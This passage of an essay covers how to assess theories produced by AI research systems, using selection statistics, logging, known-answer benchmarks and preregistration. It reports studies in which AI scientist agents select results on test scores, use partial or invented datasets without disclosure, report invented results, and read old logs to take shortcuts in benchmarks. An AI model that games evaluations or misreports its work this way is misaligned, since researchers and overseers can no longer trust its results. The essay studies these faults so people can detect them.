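Binz and colleagues have since assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, and Oh and Gobet took eighteen experiments from it that their models had not seen. The eight models they compared most closely had scored almost the same on held-out participants from the old experiments, between 0.509 and 0.537. On the new experiments their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better. All fourteen trained models had beaten the best ordinary language model in the study on the old experiments,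 but only three did on the new ones. The other eleven had been trained on 160 psychological experiments, yet they predicted the new experiments worse than a language model with no such training. Nobody could have learned this from their scores on held-out participants. The largest of the fourteen had 14 billion parameters, and Centaur, with 70 billion, may well do better.

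## Reconstructing how the result was selected

Suppose the greenhouse owner receives a short paper reporting that even-numbered trays are heavier, with *p* = 0.03. (The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if tray numbers made no difference.) The result might deserve a second look if the system tested only this rule, but if it tested forty and reported the best one, luck alone would produce a *p*-value about this low. The paper could read the same either way, so the owner has to find out what the system did before writing it.

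Reconstructing how a result was selected takes four records: the log, the code, the data as used, and the selection rule. The log lists every attempt, including the ones that failed. The code shows what each attempt computed. The data as used are the rows that went into the analysis, which may differ from the dataset named in the paper. The selection rule is how the reported result was chosen from the attempts, such as by the best score on some data, a language model's judgement, or a person's choice.

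### Four faults in two AI research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory, from AMD and Johns Hopkins University, and The AI Scientist v2, from Sakana AI. Both are open-source systems that turn a research question into a finished machine-learning paper.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not recall the answers from their training text. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule (say, exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol) determines whether the sequence is accepted. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which sequences are accepted. The researchers then set up a separate experiment for each of four faults.

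A system can make its method look good by testing it on easy datasets. Luo and colleagues gave each system a shuffled list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, hid the difficulty behind random five-letter names, and asked it to choose four. They also listed the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when the prompt left out the previous results. This could reflect a preference for easy datasets or for high published scores, since the easier datasets had higher scores by design.

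The experiment on metrics used two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted some test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other, to see whether the systems would report only the higher one. What Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on which measure the prompt listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the lower one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 never reported only the higher measure, but in three to six of every ten runs it reported neither, giving something else such as its training loss. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

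One test for leakage flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test data, and in half the runs it also flipped labels in the training data. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, even a method that knows the hidden rule should score only 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Each system did 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its runs and 97.5% in a fourth.

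Accounts of this result contradict each other. In a talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), Kasirzadeh said that the systems had peeked at test data, but the paper says, "Neither system peeks at the test data." When the researchers read the code behind the impossible scores, they found that the system had used only part of the dataset or had made up a new one, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports the paper's finding correctly. The confusion may come from the paper's conclusion, which lists leakage among the failures found.

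But the experiment could only have caught large leaks. Several of Agent Laboratory's methods scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, and a system that used test labels to raise its score from 55% to 60% would have stayed well under the limit. Both systems did use test results in another way, to decide which experiment to keep.

Both systems run many experiments and use a built-in scoring step to pick the most promising. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from a project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. A selection step that ignored test scores would still make the same choice. They did this ten times for each of 20 projects.

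| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 to 4 | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

So both systems select partly on test results, and the AI Scientist v2 does so heavily. These systems ran on language models from 2025 or earlier, but a newer model would still receive the test scores unless somebody changed the design. The experiment does not show how much this selection inflated the systems' published scores, because real experiments with good test scores usually have good validation scores too.

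Finally, Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for the faults. For each fault, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
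| Selection after seeing test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped a lot, especially with leakage, which is often visible in a line of code. But the researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, including the leakage, and real ones may be harder to spot. Even with logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, it would correctly flag about 78 of 1,000 papers and wrongly flag about 270, so a person would need to check the log before concluding that a flagged paper was faulty.

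### How much selection inflates a score

There is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty useless rules passes a significance test. An assessor may also want to know how good the best of many worthless attempts will look.

Suppose *k* methods have no true advantage over a baseline, and each measured advantage has an independent, normally distributed random error. If *x* is measured in standard errors (the typical size of that error), the chance that all *k* results fall below *x* is Φ(*x*)^*k*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single result does. It follows that the largest of 150 results is, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Someone who saw only that result would calculate a *p*-value below 0.01.

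| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | Average best result, in standard errors | Result needed after correcting for the number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 150 | more than 99.9% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Selecting on test results is bad practice, but it inflates the winning score far more when the test set is small and there are hundreds of attempts. A smaller test set gives each score a larger standard error. On 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the accuracy of a method that guesses has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the best of 150 guessers will score about 54%. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the systems chose among five candidates using 10,000 test cases. If the five had been equally good, picking the best test score would have added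 only about half a point.

The table assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten versions of the same method make mostly the same errors, so they count as fewer than ten independent attempts. But an agent can also make new attempts without changing its method, by rerunning it with different random seeds and keeping the best run, as some automated alignment researchers have done.

### Using the same test set many times

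Selection inflates a result more when the system sees each score before making its next attempt. In the earlier example of 150 guessers, an agent could keep the ones that scored above 50%, reverse the answers of the ones that scored below, and let them all vote. The vote would be right about 62% of the time on the same 1,000 cases, but 50% of the time on new ones. Each score contains a little information about the test answers, and the vote combines it.

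In practice agents seem to overfit much less than this. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks while checking their scores on a validation set. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). This agent never saw the validation set, yet it largely matched the original performance. A 32-token description can hold very little information about individual validation cases, so the methods could not have depended much on those cases. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the overfitting reported for earlier research agents to noisy evaluation, such as scoring bugs and lucky data splits.

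Agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. The advantage disappeared when another agent worked from the short description. This test caught every checkpoint that exploited the validation data and cleared 91% of those that didn't. An assessor could use the same test on a suspicious result, but it won't catch dataset artifacts, because a description such as "trays watered later are heavier" fits easily into 32 tokens.

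The simplest remedy is to keep a final set of data that nobody uses until the search is over. Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the winner at the end. A separate program does the scoring, so the agents never see the labels for the last two parts. This leaves the agents a fifth less data to train on. A small final set also gives an imprecise estimate. With 100 yes-or-no cases, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. And the final set only works once, like the greenhouse owner's fifty held-out trays.

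Another remedy is to correct for the number of attempts. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number, so after 150 attempts a result needs *p* < 0.05/150 ≈ 0.0003. This makes real effects harder to detect, and keeping an 80% chance of detecting one takes about two and a half times as much data as for a single test. The correction also requires every attempt to be counted. When each attempt depends on earlier scores, even a complete count is too low, because the system would have tried other things if the scores had come out differently.

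Limiting what the system learns from each query keeps the number of possible searches small enough to count. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether its latest model beat the previous best. They allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. Correcting for 14 million possible histories sounds hopeless, but the margin of error grows slowly:

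ε = √(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*),

where *N* is the number of possible histories, *n* the number of validation cases, and δ the accepted risk that the margin is wrong. With 5,000 cases and a total risk of 5% shared among the seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the last. The agents did as well with this feedback as with full scores, or better. The cost is that 4.7 points may be more than the improvement somebody wants to claim.

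Other methods allow more general questions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a reusable holdout, in which the analyst works freely on the training data but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits how much it reveals. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that this can handle a number of bad hypotheses proportional to the square of the size of the held-out set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives the same trade-off in terms of the data needed, which grow with the square root of the number of questions. A hundred times as many questions therefore take about ten times as much data, and no practical algorithm can do much better for arbitrary questions.

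### Two agents and one survey on vitamin D

Many theories come from a single survey with no test set. A system can still select which result to report by trying different ways of analysing the data, which preregistration prevents. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They told agent A to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and agent B to find no association. Both agents had to make analysis choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The outcome was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 27.

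| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Survey weights, which make the sample represent the population | Used | Not used in the main analysis |
| Sample | Adults | Adults, restricted further, for example to people with complete income and education data |
| Adjustment | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass index, smoking, season | Age and sex, with ethnicity optional |
| Change in PHQ-9 per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | −0.045 | +0.005 |
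| 95% confidence interval | −0.068 to −0.023 | −0.050 to +0.060 |
| *p*-value | 0.0006 | 0.855 |

The agents reached opposite conclusions, but their estimates hardly conflict. Fa and Culjak give B's result per 1 nmol/L, which makes it look much smaller than A's. In the same unit, A's estimate of −0.045 lies inside B's confidence interval. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, so its failure to find one isn't evidence that there is none. The effect is tiny in any case. By A's estimate, someone with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would score about 0.2 points lower.

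The prompts also prescribed most of the choices in the table, including the survey weights and the variables to adjust for. So the demonstration shows that a person can ask for either conclusion and get a respectable analysis supporting it, but not that an agent would produce such an analysis without being told to.

Miao and colleagues have better evidence on that, because they logged all 100 analyses by each agent. On one question, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round of ten analyses. The gap widened as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and widened again when they picked one analysis to report. In one case, two agents got almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as the baseline finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences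 between countries and then adjusted for them. A smaller gap remained even when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to attitudes.

Other researchers have found that beliefs alone matter less. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly. Encouraging it to look for supporting analyses had a much larger effect. Agents were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to declare the hypothesis supported under the strongest encouragement than under the sceptical prompt. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that giving agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. These results may differ from Miao and colleagues' because their agents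 chose one of 100 analyses, which leaves a lot of room for selection.

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents help produce from existing data, under which each claim should come with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would propose other explanations and run checks that the claim should fail if it came from confounding (a third factor that drives both variables), measurement error or an arbitrary analytic choice. For vitamin D, it might check whether the association disappears among people who exercise equally often, since exercising outdoors could both raise vitamin D and improve mood. Journals would ask for an analysis package that anyone can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. Researchers could once say that such checks took too long, but an agent can run them as easily as it produced the claim. Fa and Culjak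 would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

This seems right to me as far as it goes, but refutation has its own selection problem.

If a true claim has a 5% chance of failing each of twenty independent checks, it will probably fail at least one. An agent can also make a claim look well tested by running many weak checks and reporting only those the claim passed. So the log has to include attempts to refute the claim too, and someone should decide beforehand which failures would count against it.

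### What the log should contain

| Record | What an assessor can find with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and instruction | Whether somebody asked for a particular conclusion |
| Every attempt, with its code, random seed and time | How many attempts there were, and which ones the paper leaves out |
| The data file and number of rows in each attempt | Partial or invented datasets |
| Every score, the data it came from, and who or what saw it | Whether test results influenced the search |
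| The selection rule and any changes to it | Whether the rule, applied to the log, picks the reported result |

The log should keep the full code and output, which an assessor can sort later, because a checklist of standard choices can miss some that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 analytic choices that Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recovered from their agents' work did not fit the categories prepared for them. In one example, such a choice changed the conclusion.

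Software outside the agent's control should write the log. In pilot runs, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu found agents that confidently reported invented results, and others that recalled the published finding instead of analysing the data. Their auditing program could catch this because it compared each report with what the agent's code had produced. The log also has to cover every run of the system, because if someone runs it ten times, even a complete log of the best run leaves out the other nine.

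For older or human work there is often no log. Miao and colleagues suggest estimating what other analyses would have found. Agents with varied beliefs analyse the same data in thousands of ways, and a reviewing agent removes the analyses with major errors. The *m*-value of a reported result *t* is then

*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result ≤ *t*, share with a result ≥ *t*).

A small *m*-value means few reasonable analyses give a result as extreme as the reported one. Computing *m*-values for the immigration question cost about $100. Of the analyses human researchers had reported, 13.5% had *m* < 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if they were typical of the agents' analyses. An *m*-value depends on which agents and prompts generated the comparison, and an unusual result may come from a researcher who knew something the agents did not. A small *m*-value gives the assessor a reason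 to ask how the researcher chose the analysis.

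## Testing the system on problems whose answer is known

The log can show how a system arrived at the watering theory, but not whether the system usually arrives at true theories. A tester can check that with a known-answer test. The tester writes a program that simulates a greenhouse where light makes seedlings heavier by a set amount, uses it to generate a spreadsheet of data on 200 trays, gives the system the spreadsheet, and compares the system's theory with the rule in the program. A system that gathers its own data can run experiments in the simulated greenhouse instead.

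The tester has to compare the theory with the planted rule, because a wrong theory can also predict simulated data well. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) planted altered physical laws and scored systems both on finding the right form of equation and on predicting accurately. On altered laws for the speed of sound, a conventional symbolic regression program had a prediction error of about 0.0003, compared with 0.05 for an agent running on the language model GPT-4.1-mini. But the program found the right form only 36% of the time, while the agent did so 75% of the time. As measurement noise grew, GPT-5-mini found fewer of the right equations, though its prediction error stayed fairly stable.

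*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated particles move under strange force laws, also scores predictions and explanations separately. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used it to test software that records an agent's hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the software cut the error in predicted paths to a tenth, but the score for explanations fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

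### Recalling a law or discovering it

Language models are trained on textbooks. If the tester uses Newton's law of gravitation, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², as the hidden answer and the system returns it, the system may have derived the law from the data or may have reproduced it from its training because the problem contained the words "mass" and "distance".

One way to measure recall is to withhold the data. Zheng and colleagues did this with part of *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a set of 239 equation-discovery problems designed to prevent memorisation. That part uses familiar equations in less common forms, such as an energy equation solved for mass. Given only a description of the variables, GPT-4.1 got 35% of these equations right. The best system at the time of publication had scored only 31.5% on *LLM-SRBench* as a whole, with data. Three older models got between 2% and 7% right without data, so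 the protection against recall weakened as models improved.

*LLM-ACES* (2026) reports a less clear-cut sign of recall. For 100 rounds, a language model proposed new equations, given only its best equation so far and that equation's error. It exactly recovered 31 of 120 well-known physics equations. The errors carry some information about the data, so the model may have found a few of these by trial and error. The proposed remedy is to replace the names of variables and systems with labels such as *x*₀ and *x*₁. This removes the verbal clues, though a model might still recognise a famous equation by its form.

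Changing the law itself is a safer way to keep models from answering from memory. Zheng and colleagues altered the operators and exponents in 12 physical laws, so that in one simulated universe gravity is proportional to (*m*₁*m*₂)²/*r*^1.5. Without data, three models got none of the altered laws right, even when told in the prompt that the physics was different. Models that can run experiments sometimes still answer from memory. In one transcript, a model failed to explain its heat measurements and submitted the textbook formula, *Q* = *mc*Δ*T*.

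GPT-5 recovered 75.9% of the altered laws overall, and 40.3% in the hardest setting, where the law is one part of a larger system. Yu and colleagues have since run newer but smaller models on the same benchmark. The best, Muse-Glimmer-30B, reached 66.5% with a simple agent loop and 72.1% with their record-keeping software.

A made-up law can also be so strange that finding it has little to do with science. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore started from 118 problems in current research and modified a published formula for each. For instance, they took a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and added a term for energy lost over distance. They fitted the constants to real data and based the simulated noise on the scatter in that data. The models started with no data and chose which measurements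 to request.

Huang and colleagues also tested which published formulas fourteen models could reproduce from the list of variables alone. All fourteen could reproduce 11 of the formulas, and none could reproduce 46 others. In the simulated worlds, the models recovered at least the published part of the law 92% of the time for the first group and 61% for the second. They recovered the whole law, including the new terms, only 12–13% of the time in both groups. So memory helped with the published part of a law but apparently not with the new terms. GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering 42% of the laws in full, and 39% of those whose published form no model could reproduce.

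### Albert's five worlds

Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, used even less familiar problems in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*. They built five virtual worlds loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world has three to six instruments and about five rules, which produce behaviour unlike anything on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha keep the rules secret so that future models won't be trained on them.

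Their AI research system, Albert, divides the work among five agents. The Explorer takes the first measurements. The Theorist proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, the Director picks one, and the Technician runs the experiment. This cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. When the logs grow too long, the Chronicler summarizes them. Rowstron and Chadha ran Albert three times in each world with each language model and reported the best run.

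| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Causal inference | All but one | All |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

Scores rose sharply over about six months of model releases, but there were some rules in the last three worlds that no model found. Neither model was consistently better, so a good result in one field is only weak evidence of how well a model will do in another.

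Reporting the best of three runs overstates how well both models usually do. If a model has an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules, a single run finds 2.5 rules on average, while the best of three finds about 3.4. A scientist working on a real problem can't pick the best run this way, because the true rules aren't known.

The scoring also ignores false rules. A theory with three true rules and two invented ones gets the same score as a theory with only the three true ones. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge this and would like to add penalties. Until they do, the benchmark measures what share of the planted rules a system finds, but not what share of its claims are true, which someone given a theory needs to know. For example, a system that finds four of five rules but submits twelve claims has found 80% of the rules, even though two-thirds of its claims are false.

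In early runs, some agents tried to read logs of previous attempts that Rowstron and Chadha had left accessible. Old logs are useful evidence, and a scientist would read them too, but a score obtained this way measures how well the agent looks things up. This leakage would also have made the three runs less independent. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from each other. They advise testers to assume that agents will look for shortcuts, and to record which observations came from which experiment.

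### Worlds with nothing to find

Some of the simulated datasets should be pure noise, because tests that all contain a rule can't show whether a system would report one when none exists. In the greenhouse example, the program would draw each tray's weight at random, independently of every column in the spreadsheet, so the right answer would be that nothing in the spreadsheet predicts weight. The simulated employment programme with no true effects was a test of this kind.

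Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, included a related control and tested newer models than ARIA did. They placed models in a simulated room with balls and boxes to push or throw, let them design and install their own instruments, and gave them no research task. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law, such as a force that lifts two balls when they are close together, and the fifteenth had ordinary physics.

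Twelve models explored the ordinary scene three times each. A judging model rejected 13 of the 36 reports because they announced a new law or explained ordinary physics without adequate evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had low friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. The ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

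The judge rejected none of GPT-6 Astra's three reports on the ordinary scene, but three runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A system that raises a false alarm in 63% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 runs, all without a false alarm.

In the altered scenes, a report counted as a discovery only if it gave the right law and the model's own experiments supported every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of runs, and the other eleven models made none. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, the figure rose to 28.6%. The judge came from the same developer as GPT-6 Astra, which may have raised GPT-6 Astra's scores.

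Separating the two requirements also showed that models fail in different ways. Claude Opus 5 gave the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. For GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% of reports passed the evidence check and 19% gave the right law. It typically failed by giving an accurate but incomplete report, for instance that two red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance. A reader can rely on the claims in such a report, even though they are incomplete. A report that mixes a correct law with unsupported claims is harder to use, because on a real problem nobody has marked which claims are unsupported.

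### When the theory is a trained network

A tester can read an equation and compare it with the planted rule, but a trained network has no equation to read. Vafa and colleagues developed a way to test such networks and tried it on the one described earlier, which predicted orbits accurately but did not yield Newton's law. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on its current state, meaning the masses, relative position and relative velocity of the planet and its sun. They tested whether the network had organised what it learned around this state.

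Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises from a few examples. They made 100 small datasets, each containing 100 points on orbits and a number calculated from the state at each point. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then had every copy predict the number for the same new orbits. If the network relied on Newton's state, each copy would make nearly the same prediction for orbits in nearly the same state. But the copies often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

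The force laws the researchers recovered from the network were no more consistent. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not include distance.

Vafa and colleagues ran a control to check whether these odd formulas arose because symbolic regression had failed or because the network had seen too few examples of forces. They took a very simple model, which predicts each force from the two most similar known cases, gave it the true state, and put it through the same steps. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the procedure could find the law when a model used the right information.

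Any known-answer test needs some assurance that the answer can be found from the measurements the system is allowed to make. Otherwise, a failure may be the fault of the test. Zheng and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions built into their benchmark, a finite number of noise-free measurements is enough to identify each law. For Albert's worlds, outsiders can't tell whether the rules that no model found were just hard to find or impossible to find with the instruments provided.

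Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the latter numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining forces badly. The experiment was small, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The result for the orbit network also depends on that network's design, since Liu and colleagues later got a redesigned network to represent forces.

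### From planted rules to a real theory

Failing a fair test counts against relying on a system's theories. A system that can't recover a simple rule from clean simulated data is unlikely to do better with data from a real greenhouse. It might still find a true theory, but the evidence for that theory would have to come from other checks.

Success shows only that the system can recover rules of the kind the tester planted. For each of their 118 problems, Huang and colleagues also had the models fit a formula to the real data. Models that recovered more of the planted laws tended to fit the real data better (a correlation of 0.83 across models). But within GPT-6's results, the correlation across problems was only 0.06, so how much of the planted law it recovered in the simulated version of a problem barely predicted how well its formula fit the real version. This evidence is indirect, because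 a formula can fit well without being a true theory, but it suggests that known-answer tests are better for choosing between systems than for deciding which of one system's theories to believe.

Simulated worlds also tend to leave out the faults of real data. Rowstron and Chadha describe Albert's worlds as completely observable, but the greenhouse spreadsheet has no column for light. A system could find every planted rule in worlds where it can measure everything relevant and still produce the watering theory from that spreadsheet.

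The tester can deal with this by planting the suspected fault along with the rule. In a more useful simulated greenhouse, light makes seedlings heavier, the gardener walks from the door to the window, and the spreadsheet leaves light out. A good system would warn that watering time may be standing in for something else, or ask to reverse the order of watering. For risky choice, the tester could simulate people who follow expected utility but guess on 30% of their answers, and see whether the system reports that gambles change each other's value. (The developers of AutoCog, a system that searches for theories of human choice, have run recovery experiments with planted rules.)

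A tester who runs many such simulations can estimate how much a real result should change someone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 90% of the simulated worlds where gambles change each other's value, the system reports that they do, and that it reports the same in 60% of the worlds where people only guess. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the same report from real data raises the probability of a real effect from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If guessing produced the report in only 5% of worlds, the probability would rise to about 95%. Both figures assume that the simulated guessing resembles what real participants do, and that one of the two explanations is correct.

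## Preregistering predictions before new data exist

Known-answer tests mainly evaluate the system. To test one of its theories, a researcher can preregister a study by putting the predictions and analysis plan in a dated, uneditable record before collecting real data.

Clinical trials have long required preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes how it spread to psychology as doubts grew about published findings. In a large 2015 project that repeated psychology studies, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large. Uptake remains low in the life sciences, according to *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?* (Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues, 2026), and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that venues for AI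 research do not require preregistration.

### What preregistration fixes

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a simulation of researchers who could vary five common choices, such as which of two outcomes to report and whether to add participants. Their chance of a false positive was over 60%, compared with 5% when one analysis is fixed in advance.

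Preregistration also removes the need to count earlier attempts. If the greenhouse owner registers the useless rule that even-numbered trays are heavier and then weighs new trays, the rule has a 5% chance of passing, whether the system first tried forty rules or forty thousand. The new weights also cannot have leaked into the search, because they did not exist yet.

The evidence on how well preregistration works is mixed. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others, as one would expect if they involve less selection. But Maziarz cites one review in which about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report every hypothesis they had listed, and another that found vague plans and frequent undisclosed deviations. To catch omissions and deviations, somebody has to compare the finished paper with the plan.

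### How much a second success adds

Suppose that one in twenty of the hypotheses a system proposes is true, that a study detects a true one 80% of the time (its power), and that a false one passes 5% of the time. Out of 2,000 hypotheses, 100 are true, and 80 of those pass. Of the 1,900 false ones, 95 pass. A hypothesis that passes is therefore true with probability 80/175, or 46%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula:

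P(true, given a positive result) = (1 − β)*R* / ((1 − β)*R* + α),

where *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses (here 1/19), 1 − β is the power and α is the error rate.

Now the researcher preregisters a new study for each of the 175 hypotheses that passed the first study. About 64 of the 80 true hypotheses pass again, but only about 5 of the 95 false ones do. A hypothesis that passes both studies has a 93% chance of being true.

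Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to any number of studies. Their version also shows why failed studies need to be on record. If the owner knows only that at least two of ten studies succeeded, the probability is 38%, not 93%.

These figures depend on the invented starting rate of one in twenty. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, although a real effect can be too small to matter. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses this simplification.

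### When both studies share an artifact

The 93% figure is based on the assumption that a false hypothesis can pass the second study only by chance. But a hypothesis that fits an artifact in the dataset can pass again if the new data contain the same artifact, so the watering theory would also pass a preregistered study in the same greenhouse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of the false hypotheses (38 of 1,900) fit an artifact and pass every study that contains it.

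| Stage | True | False, fits the artifact | Other false | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 38 | 1,862 | 5% |
| Passed the first study | 80 | 38 | 93 | 38% |
| Also passed a preregistered study with the same artifact | 64 | 38 | 5 | 60% |
| Also passed another such study | 51 | 38 | 0 | 57% |

The last study makes matters slightly worse, because it loses a fifth of the true hypotheses and none of those that fit the artifact. Larger studies could raise the share true to at most 72%, because even if all 100 true hypotheses passed and no false one passed by luck, the 38 false ones that fit the artifact would still pass. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) gives this ceiling as 1 − *u*/(*R* + *u*), where *u* measures the bias (here 2%). If the first preregistered study had used a method without the artifact, the 38 could have passed only by luck, like the other false hypotheses,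 and the share true would have been 91%.

The new study should change whatever might have produced the artifact. A study of risky choice, for example, could test students in a laboratory instead of recruiting more online workers.

Using a different AI system for the second study may add less independence than it seems to. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four providers to propose hypotheses extending 102 published papers. Proposals from different providers were nearly as similar as repeated proposals from one model. For the materials science papers, taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. This evidence is indirect because systems that propose similar hypotheses don't necessarily make the same mistakes when testing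 them, but they may well overlook the same alternative explanations.

Preregistration doesn't help with trivial predictions either. In the worked example, a true hypothesis is sixteen times as likely to pass as a false one (80% against 5%). If the owner instead registered the prediction that seedlings in bright places will keep growing, it would come true for perhaps 95% of true theories and 90% of false ones. A success would then raise the probability that the theory is true from 46% to 47%. A useful prediction is one that should fail if a rival theory is true. The predictions of the final theories in *AUTO-PSYCH* never differed by much, so a study to distinguish them would need to use the few coin sequences where their predictions differ most.

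### What to freeze when the researcher is an AI

A preregistration for a human study usually describes the hypothesis in words. That description is too imprecise when a language model can turn the same sentence into several different programs.

| What to freeze | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|
| The theory, as code that produces the predictions | The system reinterprets the theory to match the results |
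| Every parameter value | The system refits the theory to the new data and presents the fit as a prediction |
| The exact version of any language model involved, with its settings | The provider updates the model under the same name |
| Prompts, word for word | A small change in wording changes the output |
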